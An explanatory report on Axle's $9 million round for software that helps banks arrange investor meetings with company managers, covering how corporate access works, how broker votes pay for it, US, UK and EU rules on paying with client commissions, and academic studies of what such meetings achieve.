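# Axle's $9 million funding round and AI agents for arranging investor meetings

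## The funding round and the business of corporate access

Axle is a New York company that sells software to help investment banks arrange meetings between large investors and the managers of publicly listed companies, a service known as corporate access. On 12 November 2026, Axle announced that it had raised $9 million in venture capital. Eniac and Bonfire Ventures led the round, and Teamworthy Ventures also invested. Teamworthy's founder, Thomas Lehrman, also co-founded GLG, a related business that sells investors conversations with industry specialists. A separate New York company named Axle, an insurance clearinghouse, raised $17.5 million in August 2026.

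Part of the money will pay for more AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model, tools and data to carry out multi-step tasks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Axle raises $9M to bring AI agents to Wall Street's meeting-makers*, reported that the new agents are meant to give bank staff a better picture of their clients and to point out opportunities. The company is also developing tools that banks could use to show clients the value of the meetings they attend. Some of this work seems to extend existing features, since the company's press release already lists a tool for valuing access. The release gives no amount for either purpose.

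Axle's release also omits the company's valuation, the size of the investors' stake, how they divided the $9 million, the names of the banks that use the product and the stage of the round. Sam Shapiro, Axle's chief executive, called it a seed round in an interview for AlleyWatch's *Axle Raises $9M to Give Investment Banks an Operating System* (2026). A seed round is an early sale of shares, before a larger one called a Series A. AlleyWatch's *The New York Tech Daily Funding Report* (2026), published a day later, uses only the looser label of venture funding. The label matters because it determines which other rounds make a fair comparison.

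### How large the round is

Axle's $9 million seed round was three times the size of the median US seed deal in the first half of 2026. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count of American venture deals, puts that median at $3.0 million, down from $3.5 million in 2025.

The multiple is smaller with other comparison groups. Carta, whose software keeps startups' shareholder records, has figures for software companies alone, and Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, put their median seed round in the first half of 2026 at $4.1 million. *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives medians of $7.8 million for the first quarter and $6.7 million for the second, based on deals in the firm's own database. Axle's round would be only about a third larger than the latest of these medians, but one law firm's deals are a narrow sample. Carta's figure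 is probably the closest match, since Axle is a software company, and the round is a little over twice that median.

Some seed rounds are far larger than the median. In 2025 three quarters of US seed deals were for $5 million or less and 9% were for $10 million or more, according to Crunchbase data cited by PipelineRoad (2026). The remaining 16% or so fell in between, as a $9 million round would. Such rounds have become more common as investors back fewer companies with more money each. Dowd (2026), in *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*, quoted a startup lawyer, Lindsey Mignano, who said that venture firms now write one $9 million seed check where they used to write three of $3 million. Axle's $9 million came from several firms, so no single check was that large. The round would look small as a Series A. The median US Series A reached $17.4 million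 over the first three quarters of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA data cited in Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026).

Without a valuation figure, we can only roughly guess what Axle is worth. Walker's *Definitive US Startup Fundraising Benchmarks for 2025* observed that startups raising large seed rounds still usually sell about 20% of the company. At 20%, a $9 million round implies a company worth $45 million including the new money. At the 18% median that Walker found in mid-2026, it implies $50 million. These estimates assume Axle is typical, and its actual valuation could be much higher or lower.

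### Who meets whom, and why a bank stands in the middle

The customers for corporate access are on the buy side, which consists of institutions that invest money, such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. The banks and brokers that sell them trading, research and access make up the sell side. The listed company belongs to neither side, and its investor relations team, which deals with current and potential shareholders, handles its part of the arrangements.

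Investors want time with managers because published accounts leave a good deal out. WeConvene, which sells competing software, says in its guide *What Is Corporate Access?* that analysts use these meetings to judge the quality of the management, the clarity of its strategy and how well it carries out its plans. US rules bar managers from privately giving favoured investors material nonpublic information, meaning undisclosed information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade. In principle, then, a meeting helps investors judge the business without giving them an early look at its results.

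The company's managers can make their case to people who might buy the shares and to shareholders who are considering selling. They also hear which parts of that case investors doubt.

The bank benefits less directly, mainly through trading commissions, the fees that investors pay brokers to carry out trades. Many investment firms divide these commissions among their brokers with the help of a broker vote, a periodic internal scoring of the brokers. The bank also hopes that a grateful management team will hire it for the next share sale or acquisition.

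Companies could call investors themselves, and some get help from firms other than banks. ICR, an investor relations firm, arranges meetings for companies and charges investors no access fee. Banks have still controlled much of the scheduling, and WeConvene gives a plausible reason: they already know the investors, publish research on the companies, and stand to gain commissions and banking business. The banks' role also affects which investors get access. According to WeConvene, how much good time an investor gets with management depends on the commissions it pays, the research it uses, the size of its holding and its relationship with the company, though WeConvene presents this as trade knowledge and gives no data.

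### The kinds of meeting

The events differ mostly in who travels and how many schedules have to be coordinated. At a conference, the bank brings many companies and investors to one place for a day or more. On a roadshow, a company's managers travel from one investor's office to the next, often through several cities. A deal roadshow promotes a sale of securities. A company that isn't selling any at the time may hold a non-deal roadshow to keep existing shareholders informed and find new ones. Both kinds require a lot of logistical work. ICR, for example, lists services ranging from target lists of investors to travel and hotels.

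A one-on-one is a private meeting between one investor firm and one company's managers, usually in a fixed time slot. Roadshows consist mostly of these meetings, and conferences set aside rooms for them alongside the public sessions. On a field trip, the bank takes a group of investors to see factories, laboratories or shops, or to visit several companies in one region.

On an expert call, the investor speaks to someone who knows an industry, such as a doctor who uses a device or a former purchasing manager, and the company under study does not take part. Axle's software also covers what banks call analyst marketing, in which a bank's research analyst visits clients to discuss ideas. In its note on Axle's earlier funding, the startup news site FinSMEs also mentions post-earnings callbacks, which are conversations held after a company reports its results.

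A conference is the hardest of these events to organise because dozens of management teams and hundreds of investors attend at once, all with their own preferences. A roadshow involves only one management team, so its schedule is a single sequence of appointments with travel time between them.

### One conference, from invitation to report

RBC Capital Markets (2026), the investment banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada, held its technology, internet, media and telecommunications conference in New York on 17 and 18 November 2026, five days after Axle's announcement. Managers from 100 companies came. Total attendance passed 600, a figure that combines investors and executives, so the investors alone numbered fewer. Some sessions were open to a whole room: an RBC analyst questioned the finance chief of the software company Datadog, for instance, and another questioned a senior executive of IBM.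 The one-on-ones went on alongside. RBC did not publish a count of them, but some arithmetic gives the order of magnitude. If each company stayed for one day and filled eight slots, the bank's staff had 800 private meetings to place. (Axle has not named its bank customers, and RBC appears here only for scale.)

Vendors of conference software provide much of the public description of how such an event is organized. They are a fair guide to what the tasks are, but they have an interest in making the work sound painful without software.

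The bank's corporate access team, or desk, starts by booking a venue and signing up companies, usually with help from the research analysts who cover them. It then invites investors, who will want to know which companies are coming. Tier1's events product, which works with the Salesforce customer database, lets a bank share its calendar of upcoming events with clients and generates a registration page for each event.

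Each investor firm then registers, lists the companies it wants to see and gives the hours when its people are free. A large firm may send several portfolio managers and analysts with overlapping requests, which someone at the firm has to reconcile. WeConvene's *Corporate Access by Role* lists this among the buy side's tasks. A company's investor relations team may also request certain investors, such as funds that tend to hold shares for years or a particular fund that sold its shares last spring. ICR advises its corporate clients on which investors they should ideally see at a conference.

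Popular companies attract more requests than they have slots, so the desk has to decide which to grant, a process called allocation. If 40 firms ask for a company with eight slots and every meeting is one-on-one, 32 are refused. The desk can refuse fewer by turning some slots into group meetings, where several investors share the managers' time and each learns what the others are asking. InvitePeople's *Corporate Access Event Software* describes a matching program that fills both kinds of meeting based on participants' preferences and availability. Tier1's sales leaflet presents the broker vote as another factor in allocation, so in practice a fund that rewards the bank well can expect higher priority.

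A granted meeting still needs a time and a room. For example, an analyst who can attend only on the first morning, which has four slots, may have won meetings with four companies. Each of those meetings must go in a different slot, and each company has seven other meetings to schedule, with investors who have their own constraints. If one company's chief executive gives a keynote at ten o'clock, that company loses a slot, the analyst's other three meetings may have to move, and each move can displace another investor's meeting.

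Teams use spreadsheets to get from the requests to the finished timetable. Shapiro told AlleyWatch that the older products work largely as event CRMs, databases in which staff log their dealings with clients, and that teams still do the coordination by hand and in Excel. WeConvene also describes its product as a replacement for email and spreadsheets. The two competitors agree on what they are replacing, though both sell the alternative and neither says how many desks still work this way.

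A desk might schedule meetings in a spreadsheet with a row for each company, a column for each time slot and an investor's name in each cell. This makes a company's day easy to read, but an investor's meetings are scattered across many rows. To check that no fund has two meetings at eleven o'clock, someone must search the whole column for every spelling of the fund's name. The spreadsheet does not record why a meeting was given its slot, so a colleague who moves it may unknowingly break a promise. Changes also keep arriving by email, and someone has to type each one in.

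Once the timetable is settled, the desk sends every participant an itinerary, but events on the day disrupt it. A flight lands late, or a fund sends two people instead of the promised one. If a finance chief arrives an hour late, the desk must move that hour's meetings to times when the investors are also free, then tell everyone affected before they go to the wrong room. Staff at the registration table need the current schedule, but several copies of a spreadsheet may be in circulation by then. Axle's software includes on-site check-in, which gives the desk a record of who turned up.

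That record matters for the last stage, the report. The desk collects investors' feedback, which Tier1's product also captures, and passes it on to the companies. It also tallies the one-on-one meetings each investor firm received, by company and level of seniority. An investor firm may attend many meetings through many brokers in a year, so a bank that cannot show what it provided has a weak claim when the firm decides whom to pay.

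## How banks came to be paid for investor meetings, 2000 to 2026

An American bank usually sends no invoice for a meeting. It relies on the investor firm to credit it in the next broker vote and then send it enough trades to make the effort worthwhile. The commissions on those trades pay for the meetings, and they come from the money of the firm's clients, such as pension savers. American and European regulators have disagreed for years about whether clients should bear that cost.

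### How a vote becomes a payment

The investor firm first estimates the commissions it will pay over the coming year and decides how much of that sum should pay for research and access rather than the trades themselves. Its portfolio managers and analysts then score the brokers. In one design, each voter divides 100 points among brokers and types of service, and votes again every quarter. The firm adds up the points and turns each broker's share into a commission target. Its traders then try to route enough orders to each broker to meet the target.

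Suppose that a fund expects to trade 400 million shares in a year and pays brokers 2.5 cents a share. It treats 1 cent as the price of carrying out the trade and 1.5 cents as payment for research and access. Ten people vote, so there are 1,000 points. One broker wins 150 of them, including 60 for access. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total commission budget | 400 million shares × 2.5 cents | $10 million |
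| Part for research and access | 400 million shares × 1.5 cents | $6 million |
| Value of one point | $6 million ÷ 1,000 | $6,000 |
| The broker's target | 150 points × $6,000 | $900,000 |
| Part of the target earned by access | 60 points × $6,000 | $360,000 |
| Trades needed to meet the target | $900,000 ÷ 1.5 cents | 60 million shares |

If the broker arranged 90 meetings for the fund that year, it earned $4,000 for each, although nobody agreed on that price beforehand. The price also depends on things unrelated to the meetings. If the fund trades half as many shares, the same 60 points bring in only $180,000. And since the total number of points is fixed, the broker can gain points only if its rivals lose them.

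The traders may not want to trade 60 million shares through this broker, perhaps because another broker executes large orders better. Under a commission sharing agreement, the fund can trade with the better executor, which sets aside the 1.5 cents a share in a pool. The fund later tells the executor to pay some of the pool to the broker that arranged the meetings. The fund still uses the vote to decide how much each broker earns, but it no longer has to trade through a broker to pay it.

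Firms run the process differently. Coalition Greenwich's *New Greenwich Report Provides Benchmarks on Critical Commission-Management Processes* covers, among other things, how firms weight the votes, how much of the result they share with brokers, and how they reconcile the services brokers say they provided with what portfolio managers say they used. The bank's own tally of meetings helps with this reconciliation, since a portfolio manager who votes in December may have forgotten a meeting in February.

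In 2014 Greenwich Associates, a research firm now called Coalition Greenwich that surveys investors and brokers, observed that brokers had begun to provide services only to clients whose trading paid for them. For *Broker Vote Mechanics* (2015), the firm interviewed 118 people who handled broker relationships, commissions or trading at US investors. It concluded that the broker vote was becoming more important as brokers looked more closely at what their research cost and earned.

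### Regulation FD and why private meetings survived it

Before 2000, an American company could give a favoured analyst or fund manager an early hint about its quarterly profits. To stop this, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in August 2000, and the rule took effect that October. It applies when a senior official, or anyone else who regularly speaks to investors for the company, gives material nonpublic information to a broker, an investment manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it. The company must then publish the same information, either at the same time if the disclosure was intentional or promptly if it was accidental. Promptly means within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later. The rule does not cover disclosures to people who agree to keep the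 information confidential.

Private meetings survived because the regulation limits what managers may disclose but lets them choose whom they meet. At a one-on-one, a finance chief can explain how a supply contract works or why the company closed a factory last year. Confirming last month's profit forecast is riskier, because the investor may infer that nothing has gone wrong since. The SEC also accepted that a skilled analyst can combine minor facts into an important conclusion, an idea lawyers call the mosaic theory. A company may disclose one of these facts privately as long as it isn't material by itself.

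This leaves a grey area, and the SEC has had mixed results in policing it. It sued the software company Siebel Systems over upbeat remarks its finance chief made in 2003 at a one-on-one meeting and at a private dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2005, finding that the remarks matched the company's public statements in substance and criticising the SEC for parsing the executive's words too closely. The SEC did better against AT&T, whose investor relations staff had phoned analysts one by one in 2016 with internal sales data so that the analysts would lower their forecasts. AT&T settled in 2022 for $6.25 million.

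Regulation FD does not deal with payment. A bank may charge an investor to attend a meeting with a company's managers, provided that the managers are careful about what they disclose.

### The American safe harbour

The US law on payment dates from 1975. Until May of that year, American stockbrokers charged fixed commission rates, so they competed for large investors by adding research and other services. Once rates could fall, investment managers feared that clients would sue them for paying any broker more than the cheapest rate. Congress responded with Section 28(e) of the Securities Exchange Act, a safe harbour that protects managers from such claims if they meet its conditions. A manager may pay a higher commission with client money if it decides in good faith that the amount is reasonable for the trading services and research it receives.

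The text left open what counts as research, and the SEC issued guidance in July 2006. Eligible research has to express reasoning or knowledge and help the manager make investment decisions. Under the guidance, meetings with company executives qualify because the executives impart knowledge. Travel costs do not qualify, so the manager may not use client commissions to pay for an analyst's flight, hotel or dinner. If a product serves both research and some other purpose, the manager has to divide the cost and pay for the non-research part with its own money.

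An American fund can therefore keep paying for access through commissions that cover a bundle of services. It doesn't need a separate price for each meeting, but it still has to judge whether the whole bundle is worth the money.

### Britain's bar of 2014

British regulators reached the opposite conclusion about the same practice. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority reported that most of the investment managers it had visited had poor control over what they bought with client commissions. Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wrote in *Changes to the use of dealing commission rules* (2014) that none of the managers visited had been able to justify access as research. Funds Europe's *FCA shakes up dealing commissions* (2014) put commissions at about £3 billion a year, which covered trading and research as well as access.

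The new rules took effect on 2 June 2014. They define corporate access as "arranging or bringing about contact" between an investment manager and a company, and they bar managers from paying for it with client commissions. Under the FCA's criteria, research must present meaningful conclusions based on analysis. A broker that books a meeting provides an introduction, and the investor draws the conclusions. The FCA likewise does not count raw data as research, even if the buyer later analyses it.

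The FCA and the SEC disagree about what the investor is buying. The FCA based its rule on what the broker does, which is mostly scheduling, while the SEC based its guidance on what an executive says in the meeting, which may well contain knowledge. Both descriptions are accurate, and each supports its regulator's conclusion.

The FCA's consultation drew 62 formal responses. Most supported the bar on paying for access with client commissions, but some raised practical problems. Conferences were one, since an investor may hear a broker's analyst present real research in the morning and meet companies in the afternoon. The FCA told managers to separate the two and charge clients only for the research. To value the research, it suggested that managers compare it with similar services that have a price, estimate the cost of producing it themselves, or ask what they would willingly pay for the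 access. If a place at the conference is worth £5,000 and the manager would pay £3,500 of its own money for the company meetings alone, clients should pay no more than £1,500.

Meetings that seemed to be free were harder to judge. For example, a fund might meet a company on a broker's roadshow when it already owned the company's shares and the company would have met it without the broker's help. Some managers had formally told brokers that they did not pay commissions for such meetings, and the FCA accepted that this could be true. But a manager that also bought research from the same broker might be hiding the price of access in its research payments, so the FCA expected it to show that trading and research alone justified what it paid.

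### MiFID II and the partial return of bundling

In January 2018 the European Union's revised Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) separated payments for research from payments for trading. Managers now had to buy research with their own money or through a research payment account, funded by a separate charge to clients. Mondaq's *New Joint Payment Option For Investment Research Introduced For Fund Managers* describes concerns that bundling the two had encouraged managers to buy duplicate or poor research and to choose brokers for reasons other than the quality of their trading, and that clients could not easily see what they paid.

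The UK, then still in the EU, applied the directive and kept its own position on access. FCA guidance still did not count corporate access as research, so managers could not buy it through the new accounts either. AFME, a European banking association, and two associations of investment managers wrote in *Payment Optionality for Investment Research (FCA PS 24/9)* (2024) that EU rules on access are similar, but that the market sees the UK as far more prescriptive. UK brokers have to price access separately from research and trading, but may put all three on one itemised invoice.

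Both the UK and the EU have since loosened the rules on research. The UK began with small companies, and its changes included an exemption that lets a manager accept free meetings with companies worth less than £200 million as a minor benefit. The manager must disclose the benefit, which must improve the service to clients and be too small to influence the manager against their interests.

In August 2024 the UK allowed managers to pay for research and trading together again. The FCA's *Payment Optionality for Investment Research* (2024) attaches conditions that the old bundles lacked. A manager must set a research budget at least once a year, based on the research it needs and not on how much it trades. It must also identify the research cost separately, share that cost fairly among clients, and review the value of what it bought. Under these conditions, more trading would no longer produce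 a larger research budget in the invented example above.

The FCA did not allow firms to pay for access in the same way as research. Industry had raised the subject with the FCA before the consultation opened, and a sizeable portion of the respondents asked for this permission, but the FCA replied that the request was out of scope. It kept the access exemption for companies under £200 million but deleted a parallel exemption for research on the same companies, which few managers had used. In May 2025 it extended joint payments to fund managers, again for research. A further change in 2026, covered in Mondaq's *Capital Markets*, concerns research published before a company first sells shares to the public.

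None of these reforms lifts the 2014 ban. In late 2026, a British manager that wants a broker to arrange a meeting with a large company still appears to have to pay with its own money, unless it can justify the meeting as a minor benefit.

The EU has made similar changes. In 2021 it allowed joint payments for research on companies worth up to €1 billion. A 2024 directive, part of the Listing Act package, removed the size limit and gave member states until June 2026 to change their laws. The directive's payment provisions cover research and trading but do not mention corporate access, so they give EU banks no clear right to include charges for investor meetings in the joint payments. National regulators may differ, however, on what counts as research.

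These reforms could make access more awkward to buy in Europe, at least administratively. Managers expect to move much of their research spending back to client money. The TRADE's *Buy-side AUM growth not equating to higher research budgets, report reveals* cites a July 2025 survey by Substantive Research, a firm that tracks research spending. In that survey, 87% of respondents predicted that clients would fund at least half of all research budgets within two years. If that happens, a manager will use one source of money to pay for an analyst's report and another to pay for a meeting with the company it covers.

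### Whose money should pay

The main argument against using client money is that the manager chooses the service but the client pays for it. A manager that spends $360,000 of client commissions on meetings loses none of its own profit, so it has less reason to ask whether the 90th meeting was worth $4,000. The meetings may also help the manager win new clients and earn more fees. Traders with commission targets may send an order to a broker that arranges good meetings when another broker would have got a better price. In 2014 the FCA said managers should examine spending from client commissions as strictly as spending from their own money, which its predecessor's visits suggest many had not been doing.

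The industry's main reply is that clients benefit too. AFME and its partners argue that meetings are integral to how managers gather information, that better information leads to better investments, and that access should therefore have the same payment options as research. They add that the British rules hurt small funds, which have less money of their own, and small companies, which attract less attention and depend more on brokers to bring them investors. Respondents to the FCA also pointed to the cost to managers of running separate payment systems for research and access.

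Another argument concerns competition. The TRADE's *Buy-side will move increasingly to client-funded research in 2026, report reveals* covers a Substantive Research survey in which 73% of European asset managers felt at a disadvantage to American rivals, with access to companies among the reasons. A later Substantive Research survey, published by Markets Media, found that some American firms have research budgets five times those of European firms of similar size and strategy. Differences that large probably affect whose calls a broker returns first. But larger budgets benefit the asset managers' clients only if the extra spending improves returns, and neither result shows that it does.

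Meetings may be useful to clients, but that does not settle who should pay for them. Analysts are useful to clients too, and managers pay their salaries out of fees. The argument about small funds is stronger, because a large manager can absorb the cost of access far more easily than a small one, and a rule meant to protect clients could leave them with fewer managers to choose from. However, AFME's paper gives no figures on how many small funds or companies have lost meetings. It also presents the views of the banks that receive the money and the managers who would no longer have to find it themselves, and the clients who would pay did not sign it.

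The British regulators' position also has a weakness. Under their rules, a conversation with a broker's analyst can count as research, but a broker-arranged conversation with the chief executive of a company the analyst covers cannot, even though an investor may learn more from the chief executive. The distinction makes sense as a description of the broker's work, but it fits poorly with a policy of letting clients pay for whatever most improves decisions about their money.

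### How much money access brings in

Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025* (2026) estimates that investors paid brokers just under $7 billion in commissions on US share trades in 2025, 12% more than the year before. The annual total is a projection from interviews with 253 equity traders at North American investors between January and June 2025. According to the firm's *Publications & Press Releases*, commissions fell from $7.4 billion in 2021 to $5.4 billion in 2023, then grew 5% in 2024. Growth of 5% and then 12% from $5.4 billion would give only about $6.4 billion in 2025, so the firm has probably revised its earlier estimates. It puts the European total at about $2.65 billion in 2025.

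Only part of this money pays for access. Axle states in its funding announcement that corporate access accounts for over 40% of broker votes at top hedge funds and is a primary driver of equity commissions. Axle gives no source, year or sample for the figure and does not define "top hedge fund".

The best available comparison is from August 2022, when Coalition Greenwich (2022) reported that more than a quarter of the commissions US equity investors spent on research and related services paid brokers for direct access to company managers. Another 17% paid for invitations to conferences and seminars where investors could meet managers. The firm's announcement also omits the sample size, but it describes a survey of the whole institutional market, and the firm does not sell meeting software.

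Axle's 40% is far higher than a quarter mainly because Axle, like most banks, counts conferences as access. Access and conferences together come to more than 42%, though that total probably overstates access a little, since investors also go to conferences to hear analysts. Axle also counts meetings with the bank's own analysts and with outside experts, and on that definition 40% might be low. According to Euromoney's *Is the brain drain over?*, the majority of each research budget goes to direct access to analysts and companies combined.

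Axle's figure is also a share of votes, whereas Coalition Greenwich's is a share of money. The two would match only if every firm paid strictly according to its vote, but some payments go to research providers outside the vote. Axle's figure covers top hedge funds, while the 2022 finding averages over hedge funds and traditional investors, some of which may care less about meetings. In Virtu Financial's *Global Commission Management Survey* (2021), 31% of 117 investor firms did not value and pay for corporate access at all. Including such firms could easily make the average lower than the figure for the keenest users.

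Axle's 40% is therefore plausible if it includes conferences, but nothing published confirms it. The second half of the company's statement is weaker. In 2022, hedge funds spent 63% of their commissions on research and related services, and traditional investors spent 51%. The rest paid for trading. If access earned 40% of the research part at a typical hedge fund, it would account for about 25% of all the fund's commissions, compared with 37% for trading, which would make it a large source of commissions but not the largest.

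At the same percentages, American investors would pay roughly $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion a year from the $7 billion pool of 2025 for direct access to managers, or $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion with conferences included. This estimate assumes that the shares have not changed since 2022. AlleyWatch calls corporate access a multi-billion-dollar driver of Wall Street revenue. US commissions for access alone probably fall just short of that, but the description could hold if it includes other countries or the banking business that access helps to win.

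## What studies of private investor meetings have found

The commissions that fund managers spend on access show that they value the meetings, but most of that money is their clients', and managers can value meetings that don't improve their trading. Researchers have therefore tried to measure what the meetings achieve, usually by matching records of meetings with records of trades. There is good evidence that brokers gain, and investors probably do too, though by much less than the most striking figures suggest. The evidence on companies is limited.

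### Why the value of a meeting is hard to measure

Investors choose when to ask for meetings, and they may ask most often when they already plan to trade. This selection problem makes it hard to tell whether a meeting led to a profitable trade. For example, a fund might meet a chief executive on Monday, buy the company's shares on Tuesday and make a profit by the end of the month. The meeting may have persuaded the fund to buy, or the fund may have decided weeks earlier, after studying the accounts, and asked for the meeting as a last check. In the second case, it would have made the same profit without the meeting.

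Brokers and companies also choose who meets and when. A bank may give its best slots to its most active clients, who may also be its most skilled, and managers may travel more when they have something to explain.

If 40 funds asked for eight slots and the bank drew lots, a researcher could solve most of this problem by comparing the winners' later trades with the losers'. None of the studies below had a lottery, so researchers compared the same investors at different times, looked at meetings whose dates the investors did not set, or read notes of what people said. They also had to find ways to identify the meetings, because companies don't have to publish whom they meet.

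### What brokers gain

*Investor Conferences and the Changing Nature of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2011) combines a calendar of conferences from 2004 to 2008 with trading records from a consulting firm that audits institutions' trading costs. The sample has 107 brokers, 65 of which hosted at least one conference. On average, a host handled 6.0% of the trading in companies that appeared at its conferences and 1.3% of the trading in other companies.

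Much of that gap has little to do with the conferences. Large brokers host more of them, and a broker is likely to invite companies whose shares it already trades heavily. The gap shrinks as the comparison becomes stricter:

| Comparison | Host's extra share of trading in a company that attended |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.7 percentage points |
| Adjusted for the broker's research on the company and its work on share sales | 3.4 points |
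| Also adjusted for the broker's average share across all companies | 1.9 points |
| Same broker and same company, in years with and without a conference | 0.5 points |

The last figure is the most convincing because it excludes the effect of any lasting tie between a broker and a company. Green and colleagues regard it as a lower limit. An analyst close to a company's managers can offer clients access every year, and a comparison between years doesn't measure the effect of that continuing access.

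The dollar estimates depend heavily on the comparison used. When the paper compares brokers that host many conferences with brokers that host few, each additional conference is associated with $11.9 million more in annual commissions. When it builds up from individual stocks, the estimate is about $3.75 million for a conference with 25 companies. The same calculation using the paper's strictest estimate, a gain of 0.65 points in the host's share of commissions, gives only about $0.7 million.

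Daily records show that the host's share of trading in a company rose to about 3.5% on the day of the conference and the day after, above the normal range, and stayed high for several more days. This timing suggests that the conference increased the host's share, and that brokers weren't merely inviting companies they already traded heavily. Investors also paid the host 0.12 cents more per share to trade these companies' stock, on an average commission of 3.26 cents.

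A later study, *The Value of Intermediation in the Stock Market* (Di Maggio, Egan and Franzoni, 2019), covers far more trades but has less about meetings. It uses over 300 million institutional trades from 1999 to 2014 to model how investors choose a broker. In the model, an investor weighs each broker's fee against the quality of its trading, its research and its knowledge of what other investors are doing. If investors keep using a broker that charges more, the extra fee indicates what they think its services are worth.

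A broker might also charge more because it is already popular, which would distort the estimates. The authors dealt with this by using brokers' usual practice of rounding fees to whole cents per share. A fee of 3 cents is 0.3% of the price of a $10 share but only 0.06% of a $50 share, so the percentage cost of trading varies for reasons unrelated to the broker's quality.

They found that investors would pay 10% to 15% more to use a broker with an analyst in the relevant sector, and another 20% to 40% if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked that analyst among the top three. These premiums do not distinguish between payment for access and payment for written research. The premium for top-ranked analysts probably includes some payment for access, because Green and colleagues quote the same magazine praising analysts for the conferences they hosted. However, hedge funds valued brokers'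 research less than other investors did, although they are among the keenest users of meetings.

*Non-Deal Roadshows, Informed Trading, and Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (Bradley, Jame and Williams, 2021) gives more direct evidence, drawn from more than 40,000 roadshows between 2013 and 2019. The data came from TheFlyOnTheWall, a financial news service that learns of roadshows partly through leaks from brokers' staff. The organising broker's commissions rose substantially in the week of the roadshow and stayed higher over the following month. The service hears of only some roadshows, but the researchers found little sign that this skewed their results.

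The same study found that roadshows can harm people who rely on brokers' research. Analysts whose firm took a company on a roadshow gave it more favourable recommendations and price targets than other analysts did. This extra optimism was typically at least three times as large as that associated with an investment banking relationship. Yet the same analysts published low profit forecasts for the company, which its managers could easily beat. If companies were choosing brokers whose analysts sincerely admired them, those analysts should also have expected good profits in the next quarter. Bradley and colleagues conclude that at least part of the optimism was a way of winning the roadshow business.

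### What investors gain

*What Are We Meeting For* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) was the first close study of who met whom. It used the records of one mid-sized company listed in New York, obtained on condition that the company not be named. Between November 2004 and March 2010, the company's senior managers held 935 one-on-one meetings with 340 investment firms. Solomon and Soltes compared these records with the firms' quarterly reports of their shareholdings to see whether investors who had met the managers bought before the share price rose and sold before it fell.

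When investors who had attended a company's private meetings increased their holdings by one standard deviation more than usual, its shares returned 4.2 percentage points more the next month, measured against similar stocks. In quarters when the same investors had no meeting, their trades did not predict returns, which suggests that general skill does not explain the result.

A fund might still request a meeting only in quarters when it has found something interesting. Solomon and Soltes therefore looked separately at conferences, whose dates neither the fund nor the company sets, and found an effect at least as large. The fund still decides whether to attend, so some selection bias remains.

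The size of the effect is more doubtful than its direction. A gain of 4.2 points in a month is very large, and it is based on 57 monthly observations of one stock. The difference between the same investors' trades in quarters with and without a meeting narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benefit also appeared only among hedge funds. If managers had been revealing secrets, pension funds and mutual funds should have profited too, so the authors think it more likely that hedge funds asked better questions or knew more to begin with.

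In *Corporate jets and private meetings with investors*, Bushee, Gerakos and Lee (2018) used about 400,000 corporate jet flights to study many companies at once. They treated a three-day period as a probable roadshow if a company's jet visited a financial centre and another city where many of the company's institutional shareholders were based. Share prices reacted more during these periods than around other flights, but they found trading gains only for companies that had complex information and rarely met investors privately.

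Inferring investor meetings from executives' flights has an obvious weakness, since an executive may fly to New York to see a customer, a lawyer or a relative. In their 2012 draft, Bushee, Gerakos and Lee found that price movements were only 3.7% larger during roadshow periods than at other times, a difference they called small. Mistaken guesses about the purpose of flights would tend to hide a real effect, and Bradley and colleagues give this as the likely reason their own results are stronger.

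Bradley and colleagues had the dates and cities of actual roadshows, so they could look at institutions based near each stop. These local investors traded the visiting company's shares 85% more than usual during that quarter. The third of stocks that they bought most heavily then beat the third that they sold most heavily by 1.43% over the next quarter, more than six times the gap for institutions elsewhere. That result is much more believable than 4.2% in a month. The researchers could not see which institutions attended, so the 1.43% figure mixes those that met the managers with nearby ones that did not.

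The richest evidence comes from *The Benefits of Access* (Becht, Franks and Wagner, 2025), which draws on internal notes from 4,700 meetings that Standard Life Investments, a large British asset manager, held from 2007 to 2015 with companies it invested in. The researchers matched the notes with each fund's daily holdings. Because the notes averaged as many as 2,200 words, the researchers used GPT-4, a large language model, to classify what people had discussed, and checked some of the results by hand.

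About two thirds of the information was soft, meaning it needed interpretation, such as an impression of whether a chairman was paying attention. The rest was hard information, mostly numbers. One note from December 2015 describes the chairman of Carillion, a construction company, as busy with a charity polo match and vague about strategy. Two weeks later the firm's analyst downgraded the shares from hold to sell, and most of the firm's funds reduced their holdings. Carillion collapsed in January 2018. The case is memorable partly because the company failed, and a similar impression of a healthy company's chairman would have been less likely to be retold.

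A 2023 draft by Becht, Franks and Wagner describes a visit in June 2007 by the managers of Severn Trent, a water company. The analyst recommended buying the shares before the meeting, found it uninspiring, and downgraded them to hold the same day. Of the 54 funds that owned the shares, 14 sold some within five trading days, cutting their holdings by 30% on average. Because the analyst's change of view was recorded in writing, it is hard to argue that the analyst had arranged the meeting to confirm a decision to sell.

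Across all the meetings that fund managers attended, the average fund that traded increased its holding by 3.2% a day over six days. In the study, a hypothetical portfolio that bought the stocks the funds bought most after meetings, and bet against those they sold most, earned 1.8% a month after adjusting for risk. A similar portfolio based on trades without meetings earned 0.49%. In *What Do Investors Learn in Private Meetings*, a summary of the study, Becht, Franks and Wagner put the funds' actual gains far lower, at 0.15% to 0.19% of each position over the six days.

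The actual gains are the better guide to what a meeting is worth, because most positions did not change after a meeting. Funds traded less when the notes were open to several interpretations. On a $10 million holding, the gain would be $15,000 to $19,000 before the cost of anyone's time. That is well above the $4,000 price of a meeting in the invented broker vote earlier, but the estimate is sensitive to the assumed trading speed. In the 2023 draft, the gains fell close to zero if the funds were assumed to have traded slowly during the day.

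Small gains could still add up, since professional investors attend many meetings. IR Impact's *How IROs can navigate potentially perilous private meetings* (2023) describes a survey of more than 300 experienced investors who averaged 23 private meetings a quarter.

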